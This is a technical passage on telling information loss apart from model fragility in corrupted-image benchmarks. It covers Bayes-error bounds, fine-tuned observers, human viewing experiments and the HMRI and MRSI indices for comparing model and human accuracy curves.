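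*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses V-usable information to measure, in bits, how difficult a dataset is for a family of models, which allows comparison across models and datasets. The pointwise version, for a single item, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer with the image, minus the same logarithm without the image. With 16 equally common classes, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 after seeing a blurred photograph has gained 3 bits. If it gives the right answer a probability of only 1/64, the value is −2 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would have done better to ignore the input. On a corrupted image, this means the remaining pixels misled the model rather than merely giving it no information.

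The usable information in blurred photographs is defined by the best model in the family on those images, and finding that model requires training on them. The log loss of a network trained on clean photographs therefore does not measure that information. Training on corrupted images can show that a corruption left more information than the original model's score suggested.

### What a successful observer proves

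No observer's expected accuracy can exceed B, so the earlier comparisons between models gave a minimum for fragility. The successful observer can be any person or program, regardless of how it works or whether it is useful for anything else.

Even if every person and every model fails, that doesn't set an upper limit on B, because they may all miss the same evidence. Setting an upper limit requires an argument about the corruption itself, such as that an entirely black image contains no evidence of what the object is. Without such an argument, the only general limit is that B on the corrupted images can't exceed B on the clean ones.

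Combining observers validly requires a rule, such as a majority vote, that chooses an answer without using the answer key. Counting an item as answerable if at least one of ten models gets it right fails this requirement and gives credit for lucky guesses. With 16 equally common classes, ten models guessing independently on a blank image have a 48% chance that at least one is right.

### Training a model on the corruption

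Models tested on ImageNet-C may not be trained on its corruptions, but a separate model trained on them can serve as an expert observer of the images. Its score is a lower bound on B.

A small experiment by Shen and colleagues provides such bounds. They used ordinary gradient descent to fine-tune all the weights of a ResNet-50 on corrupted versions of about 12,000 ImageNet training photographs. They say that five passes through the data are usually enough to show some progress. They did the same with SIN, a version of the network trained on images with altered textures. They average accuracy over visual change, a scale from 0 (no loss of image quality) to 1 (all visual information distorted).

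| Corruption | Network | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | ResNet-50 | 0.468 | 0.647 | 0.179 |
| Frost | ResNet-50 | 0.429 | 0.575 | 0.146 |
| Median blur | ResNet-50 | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.162 |
| Glass blur | SIN | 0.334 | 0.572 | 0.238 |
| Frost | SIN | 0.423 | 0.517 | 0.094 |
| Median blur | SIN | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.128 |

At least 17.9 points of the standard ResNet-50's error under glass blur, and 14.6 points under frost, were therefore not information loss. B is a property of the images, not the network, so the better of the two fine-tuned models sets the bound for both. SIN gained 23.8 points on glass blur from its own fine-tuning, but its original score was 31.3 points below the fine-tuned ResNet-50's, so at least 31.3 points of its error were not information loss. These figures are minimums from a brief training run, and people still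 did better on average than the fine-tuned networks.

Fine-tuning may also have changed accuracy on clean images. If the network became better at recognising objects in general, some of the gain would have nothing to do with corruption. The higher score would still be a valid lower bound on B, but not all of the gain could count as model fragility, which concerns only the fall from the clean score. The averages don't list clean accuracy separately, but they include the share of images on which the network gives the same answer before and after corruption. For the ResNet-50, this share rose from 0.502 to 0.744 under glass blur and from 0.473 to 0.678 under frost. A general improvement in recognition wouldn't necessarily make answers more stable, so most of the gain probably came from handling the corruption better.

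Fine-tuned models may also learn quirks of the corruption program. Suppose a frost program overlays pieces of a few stock photographs of ice. A network could learn to discount those photographs, which would help it on the benchmark but not on a real frosted windscreen. The bound would still be correct for the benchmark's images, because B assumes an observer who knows the program, but it wouldn't apply to natural frost. A quirk that revealed the label would be more serious, as could happen if the program treated some classes differently. Shen and colleagues drew the corruption settings at random, independently of the image, which rules out the simplest form of this problem.

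Gains on a corruption that the model never trained on are harder to attribute to quirks of the program that generates it. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, trained two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on several kinds of damaged images and measured how much degradation each could tolerate. Training on blur also improved tolerance of noise, and a network trained only on blur can't have learned the quirks of a noise program. Training on snow, fog and rain helped less. Parde and colleagues attribute this to the milder damage, and networks trained on mild noise were similarly weak. A specialist trained on mild damage may therefore give a needlessly low bound for severe conditions. The results come from a conference poster whose abstract reports no threshold values, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size.

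An average over all levels of damage doesn't show where the gain occurred. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 could have improved mostly on lightly frosted images and hardly at all on the worst ones, where information loss is most likely. Separate bounds for each condition would be more useful.

### Estimating the Bayes error directly

Estimating the Bayes error directly would avoid the search for better observers. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple method for two classes. It takes a soft label c for each item, the probability that the item belongs to the first class, and averages the smaller of c and 1 − c over all items. If the soft labels for three items are 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, the estimated Bayes error is (0.01 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3, or about 24%. The method needs neither a trained model nor the images.

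Estimating the lowest achievable error requires the true class probabilities. The usual substitute is the share of human votes for each class, which can bias the estimate in either direction. With few voters per item, the estimate tends to be too low, and with one voter it is always zero. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this downward bias is at most 0.28 percentage points when separating animals from other objects in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with roughly 50 votes per image. The earlier bound allowed 55.7 points.

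The more serious bias arises because the voters saw only the 32-by-32-pixel versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, while the original labels effectively date from before the photographs were shrunk. This resembles a corruption benchmark, which attaches a clean label to a degraded image. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (Khandale, 2026) reports a Bayes error of 1.2% on the animal task, estimated from human votes. But Ushio and colleagues cite a Vision Transformer with an error of 0.05%, far below the minimum that the votes imply. Unless the model had effectively learned the test set, the voters were unsure about animals that could have been identified from the pixels.

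Bayes error estimates based on a model's probabilities are also unreliable. Khandale varied a classifier's temperature, which changes how confident its probabilities are but not its answers. On the animal task, its test error stayed at 1.45% while the estimated Bayes error ranged from 0.15% to 19%. On each of eight tasks, the highest estimate was 56 to 980 times the lowest.

Calibration, which adjusts probabilities so that items given 70% turn out positive 70% of the time, doesn't solve this alone. Ushio and colleagues consider two classes that are equally common and perfectly separable. A predictor that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true error is zero. In the same way, a calibrated model's weakness could be mistaken for information loss. They prove that with isotonic calibration, the estimate converges to the true Bayes error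 as long as the soft labels rank the items in the right order. Their proof covers only two classes, and nobody has shown that human votes or model outputs rank corrupted images correctly.

Theisen and colleagues took another approach, using a generative model called a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into realistic images. Because the transformation is invertible, the generated images have the same Bayes error as the random numbers, which they can compute. The result is exact for the generated images, but its accuracy for real images depends on how closely the generated ones match them. For CIFAR-10 the estimate was 2.46%, although a published model had already reached an error of 0.3%. The estimate exceeded the best published error on six of their 11 datasets, so it can't be relied on to show that a model's remaining errors are unavoidable. The method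 also ran out of memory at image sizes well below those of ordinary photographs, and they tested nothing larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

Methods that start from images with ordinary labels have to compare similar images, because each exact image occurs only once. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) notes that counting the labels attached to identical inputs gives no defined answer, and averages over nearby inputs instead. The number of samples this needs grows very quickly with the number of pixels. Even on the much simpler case reports, where the right answer is known, Dai and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour estimates from 4,000 samples were often too high in two of their three domains. If the Bayes error is overestimated, B is too low, and errors that a better model would avoid are counted as unavoidable.

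Corruption benchmarks lack most of what these estimators need. They usually have one label per item, taken from the clean image, and often hundreds of classes. The corruption program can produce any number of damaged copies of a photograph, but every copy has the same label, so the copies can't show how often a photograph with a different label would have produced the same damaged picture.

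## Measuring what people can still see in corrupted images

Human accuracy is a natural choice for a lower bound on the best possible accuracy on corrupted images, but it depends on how long people look, which answers they can choose from and how researchers combine their answers.

### A viewing experiment, step by step

Several studies use a procedure from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018). *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) used it to record 85,120 answers from 90 participants on 17 sets of altered images.

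The researchers took photographs in equal numbers from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane. For 12 of the 17 image sets, they applied a degradation such as blur, noise or reduced contrast, usually at several strengths. Each participant sat in a darkened room, 107 cm from a calibrated screen. A picture about 5.6 cm wide appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, a random pattern that interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. The participant then clicked on one of the 16 categories and had to guess if unsure.

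Before the experiment, participants took an eyesight test, named all the categories and practised on 320 undamaged pictures. They were told whether each practice answer was right but got no feedback on the test images, which limited their chance to learn the corruption. They could earn a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy. Only four participants were tested on each of the 12 degradations, and each gave more than a thousand answers. The human ceiling for a condition is their average accuracy.

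### How the procedure moves the ceiling

The 200-millisecond limit makes the comparison with neural networks fairer, because many networks process an image in a single pass, and the short display and the mask limit people to something similar. But to estimate how much information is left in an image, it is better to give people enough time to do as well as they can. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that more time might raise human accuracy, so a ceiling measured with brief viewing may be too low.

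The number of options sets the score for pure guessing. If people recognise 40% of the images and guess on the rest, they score 44% with 16 options and 70% with two. When guesses are spread evenly over K options, the share of images recognised is

r = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where a is the measured accuracy. This assumes that people either recognise an image or know nothing about it, whereas in practice they can often rule out some of the options.

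The answer options also determine how much detail people need. The 16 categories cover 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and group all the dog breeds together, since most people can't name a hundred breeds. A ceiling of 90% on this task therefore doesn't show that 90% of the images still contain enough detail to identify a breed. To compare a network with people, Geirhos and colleagues average its probabilities over the classes in each category.

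Crowdsourcing provides many more participants than a laboratory but less control over what they see. A dim screen can hide a low-contrast object that would be visible on a calibrated one, and an online participant may sit too far away or be distracted. These problems are likely to lower the accuracy ceiling estimated from participants, and the drop may be mistaken for an effect of the corruption.

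How researchers combine people's answers can matter as much as the viewing conditions. Suppose five people each get 70% of the images right in a two-way choice, and their errors are independent. Their average accuracy is 70%, but their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Real errors overlap because some images are hard for everyone, so the gain would be smaller. Researchers can also use the best participant's score as the ceiling, provided they choose that person using other images, because the top scorer on the test images may just have been lucky. Counting an image as recognised if any of the five got it right would reward lucky guesses, as it does with models.

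Memory can make the ceiling too high. Someone who has just seen a clear photograph of a red car may recognise it under heavy blur, even if they could not have identified the car from the blurred picture alone. Researchers therefore avoid showing one person two versions of the same photograph. They can still show the same corrupted image to several people, which they need to do to find out which images people fail on.

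### When models overtook brief human viewing

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three leading networks of the time on images with 12 kinds of distortion, and people did better on nearly all of them. But networks trained on a particular distortion consistently beat people on that distortion. The distorted images therefore still contained some evidence that people missed.

By 2021, the best models no longer needed special training on each distortion. Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and found that some exceeded human accuracy on 12 of the 17 sets, including low contrast and random noise. People remained ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and blurred photographs. Of these five, corruption benchmarks normally include only blur. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and averaged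 82.9%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.9%. Where a model beats people, its accuracy gives a tighter lower bound on the best possible accuracy than human accuracy does.

Geirhos and colleagues excluded from these averages every condition in which average human accuracy was below 20%, as well as the easiest condition of each degradation. The 20% rule removed 20 conditions, including images with 3% and 1% of their original contrast. Their reason was that comparing errors is futile once people are guessing at random, but random guessing among 16 categories is right only 6.25% of the time. By the formula above, people who score 20% recognise about 15% of the images, so some of the excluded conditions may still have contained recognisable objects.

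Because everyone in a group saw the same pictures, the researchers could also check whether people and models failed on the same ones. They used error consistency, which measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means that a model and people fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their failures overlap no more than they would by chance. Noisy Student scored 0.17. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, had the highest score of any model, at 0.28.

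For example, if a person gets 70% of the images right and a model gets 80% right, chance alone would make them agree on 62% of the images. If they agree on 70%, their error consistency is 0.21, and the model is right on two thirds of the images that the person gets wrong. With 16 options, few of those successes would be lucky guesses, so most of these images must still contain useful evidence. Treating every image that one person misses as unanswerable would discard these images.

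Later studies have tested more people and increased the corruption in smaller steps, most notably the experiments by Shen, Hu and colleagues with 7,718 participants.

### The range of change that people tolerate

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human data to write requirements for machine vision. If a range of image changes doesn't affect people's performance, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. Hu and colleagues call these changes the human-tolerated range, which they estimated with about 2,000 participants.

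They needed a common scale for different corruptions, and program settings don't provide one. Brightening a dark photograph may reveal the objects in it, while the same setting can wash out a bright photograph. They therefore defined visual change, written Δv, from the images themselves:

- Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is a score that compares a corrupted image with its original. It uses a statistical model of natural scenes to estimate how much of the original's visual information a viewer could still extract. A score of 1 means nothing is lost, and a score above 1 means the change has improved the image. A second quality score identifies changes too faint to see.

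Hu and colleagues started with 50 programs that alter images, including those in ImageNet-C. They kept the ones that matched a hazard on a safety checklist for computer vision and could vary smoothly in strength, then chose one for each hazard. This left eight: changes to the red, green and blue values (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

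For each corruption, they made 1,000 pairs of original and corrupted ImageNet photographs, covering the full range of visual change the corruption could produce. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and chose "car" or "not car". No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. Qualification tests and sanity checks screened out people who misunderstood the task or answered carelessly. Five people judged each image, giving 40,000 answers for the corrupted images and 40,000 for the originals. The team also ran a smaller experiment with four corruptions on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

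To find the edge of the tolerated range, Hu and colleagues looked for the visual change at which human performance drops significantly. They sorted the image pairs by visual change, divided them into equal intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to compare human accuracy in each interval with accuracy on the originals. The paper's rule for interpreting the test is ambiguous.

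Accuracy can fall without the drop being statistically significant. If people get 95% of the originals right, then in an interval with 100 answers, 91 correct wouldn't be a significant drop at the usual 5% level, but 90 would. With 1,000 answers, a fall to 93.5% would be significant. A smaller experiment can therefore produce a wider tolerated range just because it is worse at detecting a decline.

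They estimated a second threshold for stable answers, which marks where people start to give a corrupted image a different answer from its original, whether or not either is correct. These are the thresholds in the results table of Hu and colleagues (their running text gives slightly different values for brightness):

| Corruption | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: stable answers | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: stable answers |
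|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |

When the contrast of ImageNet images was changed, people's answers became less stable at a visual change of 0.28, although their accuracy held until 0.77. Corrected mistakes on some images may have offset new mistakes on others, leaving average accuracy unchanged. Sampling noise may also contribute, since the baseline for stable answers comes from only the 5% of pairs with the least visual change.

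### Equal visual change, unequal answerability

Visual change is not a good measure of answerability because people start to fail at different values for different corruptions. On ImageNet, they start to fail at 0.48 for colour jitter and 0.98 for defocus blur. A blurred photograph can lose nearly all its fine detail and still show the outline of a car. The low threshold for colour jitter is harder to explain, but VIF is usually computed from brightness alone, so it may give colour damage too little weight.

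The threshold also depends on the dataset. For frost, it is 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, where the images look blurry even before corruption. A visual change of 0.7 from frost is therefore within the tolerated range for ImageNet but outside it for CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues say that human data are specific to a task, a type of image and a class of changes. They found that random subsets of their ImageNet data gave statistically similar accuracy curves, so the thresholds can probably be reused for new images of the same kind.

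The threshold at the end of the tolerated range marks where people start to have difficulty, and they may still recognise most images well beyond it. Some images within the range may also be unreadable, as long as there are too few to cause a significant drop in the average.

The thresholds give some idea of how severe ImageNet-C is. Hu and colleagues report that its images cover a smaller range of visual change than people tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, and a larger range for brightness. This suggests that people can still tell cars from other things in many of the noisy, blurred and frosted images, even at high severity levels. It doesn't show that they can do ImageNet's own task of choosing among a thousand classes on those images.

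### Testing models within the tolerated range

Hu and colleagues next tested 13 image classifiers on corrupted images from within the tolerated range. The first requirement was that accuracy should be no lower than on the originals. The second was that predictions should be as stable as under the mildest changes, which can be checked without correct labels. To pass either one, a model had to show with 95% confidence that it had no shortfall:

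estimated shortfall + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

None of the models met the requirements at this level of confidence, but for some this is weak evidence of fragility. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy on the car task fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. This drop of 0.45 points is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.61 points, so it could easily be chance. With that much uncertainty, ResNet-50 would have to score a full point higher on the corrupted images than on the originals to pass the accuracy requirement, but it could gain only 0.47 points before reaching 100%.

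Some of the drops on CIFAR-10 were much larger. RLAT, a network trained to resist small deliberate perturbations, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that caused no significant drop in human accuracy. It also ranked first of seven networks on the standard benchmark's JPEG images, but fifth on JPEG images sampled evenly across the program's settings within the tolerated range. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to the benchmark's bias toward mild changes.

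The human data alone don't prove that RLAT's accuracy fell because the model is fragile. If people score 90% on both clean and corrupted images, the best possible accuracy on the corrupted images is at least 90%. A model that falls from 99% to 91% is still above that bound. Blaming the model requires the further assumption that if corruption doesn't lower human accuracy, it also removes little information a better observer could use. This is plausible for large, obvious objects, but less so when the model relies on fine detail that people don't notice in 200 milliseconds. Longer viewing or a majority vote would raise the bound and so weaken the assumption needed.

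### Quality scores as a substitute for people

Computing quality scores for millions of images is much easier than running human experiments, but researchers usually calibrate these scores against ratings of how good a picture looks, and the raters don't have to say what is in it. The thresholds above show that even VIF needs a separate human experiment for each corruption and dataset before it can indicate what people can recognise.

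Two studies from 2025 examine whether image quality scores can predict when models will fail. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tests four scores that don't need a clean original, using three networks on ImageNet-C. It measures prediction with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly classified image ranks above a randomly chosen misclassified one. The quality scores had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.60, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

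Drenkow and Unberath offer a causal explanation. The image determines both its quality score and the network's answer, but the two may depend on different features of the image, so a low score doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. This argument doesn't rule out a correlation, because two effects of the same cause often vary together, as they partly acknowledge. The measured AUC values are therefore stronger evidence than the causal diagram.

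Scores that take the task into account did better. Drenkow and Unberath used one network's highest class probability to predict whether another network would be right, which raised the AUC to between 0.81 and 0.85. A score based on how well CLIP matches the image to the class names, without training on ImageNet, reached 0.67 to 0.69.

*Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (Wang, Zhang and Lin, 2025) reports a similar pattern at a larger scale. Wang, Zhang and Lin made 250 degraded versions of each of 10,000 photographs and recorded how 75 models performed on them. They then used rank correlation to compare seven quality scores designed around human vision with the models' results. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.24 to 0.39 for classification and 0.32 to 0.54 for detection and segmentation. A score trained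 on the models' results reached 0.70 for classification and about 0.81 for the other two tasks. The study didn't test VIF, so it doesn't show how well Δv would have done.

A single quality score can mislead, partly because the effect of damage depends on where it is. Wang, Zhang and Lin sometimes damaged the main object more than the background and sometimes did the reverse. Model performance fell quickly as damage to the object increased, but gradually as damage to the background increased. A score averaged over the whole picture can miss this difference. For example, blurring a small number plate makes it unreadable but barely changes the average quality of a street scene.

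A score that predicts model errors well may still be a poor substitute for human judgments. Suppose every current network fails on lightly frosted images that people find easy. A score trained on those networks would correctly predict the failures and rate the images as poor. Excusing the errors because of that rating would hide the fragility that the benchmark is meant to measure. The causal model of Drenkow and Unberath can't separate information loss from model fragility either, because it assumes that the correct label can always be worked out from the image.

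Agreement between models doesn't show whether an image is missing evidence or the models share a weakness. Wang, Zhang and Lin repeatedly split their models into two groups and compared the image ratings calculated from each group's accuracy. The average correlation was 0.91 for classification and 0.96 for detection and segmentation. The same images are clearly hard for different models, but either explanation fits this result, as it does the similar losses of the 2019 detectors. People have to look at the images to tell which is right.

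### Human baselines for vision-language models

Some studies of vision-language models use the model's own failures to judge when the visual evidence has become too poor. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), a study of why these models make mistakes, starts with images that a model recognises reliably. It adds increasing amounts of blur, noise, JPEG compression and downsampling, and keeps the first version that the model fails to recognise as an example of poor visual evidence. This method finds the point at which each model fails, but a person might still recognise the same image easily.

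*DistortBench* (2026) includes a human baseline, but its task is to identify the type of distortion in an image, not the content. Three annotators did this for 256 images. Among the images on which at least two annotators agreed, their majority vote was right for all seven with Gaussian blur but only six of the 16 with white noise. Someone who confuses white noise with another kind of noise may still recognise the object in the image, so these results don't show how much of the content people can see. Leaving out the images on which no two annotators agreed also probably removes some of the hardest cases. The samples are small too, and seven correct answers out of seven could come from people whose true accuracy is only 70%.

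Measuring a human ceiling for visual question answering would require people to answer the benchmark's own questions from the corrupted images, with enough time to read each question and study the image. A second group should answer the same questions without images, since only the difference between the two groups' scores shows how much people learned from the corrupted images.

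## Scoring a model against the human accuracy curve

A human ceiling measured at one corruption strength provides only a single number to compare a model with. Shen and colleagues measured how human accuracy falls over the whole range of visual change (Δv), from 0 to 1, and compared models with that curve. They released the work in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at WACV, a computer vision conference.

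### From single answers to a curve

The study covers 14 corruptions: four kinds of noise, six kinds of blur, frost, changed brightness and two ways of altering colour. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 7,718 people gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted photographs and 50,000 on the originals. The study kept the 200-millisecond view, noise mask and choice of 16 categories from the 2021 laboratory study. Each person gave about 16 answers, whereas most participants in the laboratory study gave more than a thousand. Shen and colleagues chose a crowd to measure an average person's accuracy, with less influence from unusual individuals.

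To build a model's curve, they took a random photograph, applied the corruption at a random setting from the program's full range, and calculated Δv for the result. They did this 50,000 times per corruption, sorted the images into 40 bins by Δv, and calculated the model's accuracy in each bin. Then they fitted a smooth curve that starts at the model's accuracy on clean images and can only fall as Δv rises. The area under the curve is the model's average accuracy with every level of visual change weighted equally.

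The human curves come from far fewer answers, about 5,000 per corruption. If these are spread evenly over 40 bins, each bin has 125 answers and a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points where accuracy is 50%. Smoothing reduces this noise by drawing on neighbouring bins.

The score gives every level equal weight, but Shen and colleagues say that other weights may suit some uses better. Someone testing a system for the Arctic, for example, might give heavy snow more weight.

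### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

ImageNet-C uses five preset settings per corruption, so its images cluster around certain values of Δv. Shen and colleagues counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images, and compared ImageNet-C with their own test set on the nine corruptions that both include:

| Corruption | ImageNet-C | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
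| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

The gaps affect the score because ImageNet-C averages over the images it contains, and ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian noise images with Δv below 0.5. A model that gets 90% right below 0.5 and 40% right above it would average 65% over the whole range but only about 40% on such a set.

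ImageNet-C's defocus blur images all fall between 0.2 and 0.8. In the earlier car recognition experiment, people could still recognise cars with defocus blur up to 0.98, so the benchmark may contain few images blurred enough to make people fail at an easy task.

The new test set also has gaps. It contains few images with mild shot noise or impulse noise, because the amount of noise grows exponentially with the program's setting and the settings are chosen at random. In that range, the curve depends mostly on its starting point, the accuracy on clean images.

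### Two indices for curves that cross

A model can trail people on lightly damaged images and beat them on badly damaged ones, and a single average hides this. Shen and colleagues therefore use two indices. Write A_h and A_m for the areas under the human and model curves. Write L_h for the area between the curves where people are ahead, and L_m for the area where the model is ahead. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) and the model robustness superiority index (MRSI) are

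HMRI = 1 − L_h / A_h

MRSI = L_m / A_m

HMRI is 1 if the model matches or beats people at every level of visual change. MRSI is 0 if the model never beats people at any level.

Suppose human accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% at Δv = 0 to 20% at Δv = 1, and a model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 40%. The lines cross at Δv = 0.5, and both average 60%. The area where people are more accurate is a triangle 0.5 wide and 0.2 high, so L_h is 0.05. L_m, the area where the model is more accurate, is the same by symmetry. HMRI is 1 − 0.05/0.6, or 0.92, and MRSI is 0.05/0.6, or 0.08.

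Dividing the model's average accuracy by the human average gives exactly 1 here, which wrongly suggests that the two perform alike. Computing the ratio at each corruption level and then averaging is more misleading. The ratio rises from 0.8 on clean images to 2 at the most severe corruption and averages 1.10, so the model appears 10% better than people even though it gets no more images right. The ratios above 1 under severe corruption offset real shortfalls on cleaner images.

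The ratio also becomes unstable when people are close to guessing. With 16 categories, people who see nothing guess right 6.25% of the time on average, but their measured accuracy over 125 answers would typically fall between 4% and 8%. A model that scores 10% would get a ratio between about 1.2 and 2.4. Subtracting the guessing rate first makes this worse, since the divisor then approaches zero.

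Using people as the baseline in the corruption error formula moves the instability to the mild end of the range, where human errors are rare. Shen and colleagues rejected this option, saying it can't determine whether a model exceeds people. That objection is fair for an average over many levels, but at a single level, an error ratio below 1 shows that the model does exceed people.

HMRI avoids the unstable ratios because it adds up the human lead before dividing by the area under the whole human curve. But it counts only the model's dips below the human curve, so random error would put a model that truly equals people slightly below 1. A model that only guesses scores above zero, with an HMRI of about 0.08 if people average 82%.

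### From an index to a number of avoidable errors

HMRI also provides some information about model fragility. Where people are more accurate than the model, the model could have avoided the errors that make up the gap, so L_h is a lower bound on the model's avoidable error, averaged over the range.

Shen and colleagues give enough figures to calculate this for a standard ResNet-50 on three corruptions. Both HMRI × A_h and (1 − MRSI) × A_m equal the area under the lower of the two curves, so the human average follows from the other three numbers:

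| Corruption | Human average | ResNet-50 average | HMRI | MRSI | Avoidable error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84% | 53.2% | 0.635 | 0.000 | 31 points |
| Frost | 81% | 42.9% | 0.521 | 0.011 | 39 points |
| Glass blur | 82% | 46.8% | 0.569 | 0.003 | 35 points |

Under frost, at least 39 of the network's 57 points of error were avoidable. The earlier comparison with fine-tuned networks established only about 15 avoidable points for frost and 18 for glass blur, so human accuracy gives a much tighter bound. The other 18 points under frost could come from either information loss or model fragility.

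Some of ResNet-50's avoidable error might already be present on clean images, and that part wouldn't count as fragility. It is probably small, because Xu and colleagues found that models typically exceed human accuracy on undamaged or lightly damaged images.

### How the models scored

Shen and colleagues say they tested 21 models, but they list only 19. No model reached an accuracy HMRI of 1 under Gaussian or uniform noise, and the researchers conclude that none can match human accuracy over the full range. The gaps were largest for blur. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, generally came closest to people.

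Under Gaussian noise, the three best models were DINOv2 Giant (a large transformer trained without labels), DeiT-B (a smaller transformer), and a version of ConvNeXt-L. They outperformed people only above a Δv of about 0.85. Where any model did better than people, the margin was mostly tiny.

The uniform noise results show why one index isn't enough. DeiT-B had a higher HMRI than the smaller DeiT-S but a lower MRSI. Below a Δv of 0.8, DeiT-B was more accurate than DeiT-S and closer to human performance. Above that, its accuracy collapsed, while DeiT-S stayed more accurate and exceeded the human curve by more. DeiT-B is therefore the better choice when most of the noise is expected to be moderate.

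The models scored better on the stability of their answers than on accuracy. The three best models reached an HMRI of 1 for stability under Gaussian noise, and every model beat people when the visual change was small. But the comparison favours the networks. A network normally gives the same answer for the same file every time, so its curve starts at 100%. No participant saw both versions of a photograph, so the human score comes from comparing the answers of different people, who may disagree even about a clean picture.

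### Where people miss surviving evidence

Above a Δv of 0.85, the three models recognised more of the noisy photographs than people did, so the pixels still contained evidence that people couldn't use in 200 milliseconds. Human failure is therefore the least reliable sign of information loss under heavy damage, where that loss is most likely. For Gaussian noise, the human curve gives the better lower bound on the best possible accuracy over most of the range, but a model's curve gives a better one near the upper end.

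An HMRI of 1 would therefore not show that a model's remaining errors are unavoidable. It would only show that people do no better.

People also respond almost identically to corruptions that affect models differently. The human curves for all four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, and so were those for five of the six blurs. Above a Δv of 0.8, however, models did better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. We can't tell from the human curves whether uniform noise leaves more usable evidence that people don't pick up or the networks have a particular weakness to Gaussian noise.

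Shen and colleagues note that, because of this similarity, researchers could reuse one human curve for a whole family of corruptions. They suggest finding such families by asking people whether two pictures have the same kind of damage, which takes about five minutes, compared with five and a half hours for a full experiment. But failing to detect a difference between two curves doesn't prove that they are equal, so a reused curve is less certain than a measured one.

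Other studies also suggest that people and networks rely on different evidence in degraded images. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that the error patterns of people and networks diverged as the signal grew weaker.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested how much evidence remains in images with six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They set the strongest level so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. They then fine-tuned a larger transformer on these distortions. Averaged over the five levels, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images broken into bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. Its accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%, so better recognition in general can't explain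 the gains.

The gains were largest at the strongest levels, where at least one of the two reference observers had been close to guessing. Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuned scores as an upper bound on what an ordinary model can be expected to reach, but the best possible accuracy may be higher.

### Has the gap between people and models closed?

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues reported that the best models outperformed people on 12 of their 17 sets of altered images. Shen and colleagues concluded that the gap between models and people is larger than that study had detected. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different criteria for beating people, different corruptions and different models.

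Geirhos and colleagues compared average accuracy, while an HMRI of 1 requires a model to at least match people at every level. If the model in the straight-line example were one percentage point more accurate at every level, it would beat people on average, 61% to 60%, but its HMRI would be only 0.92.

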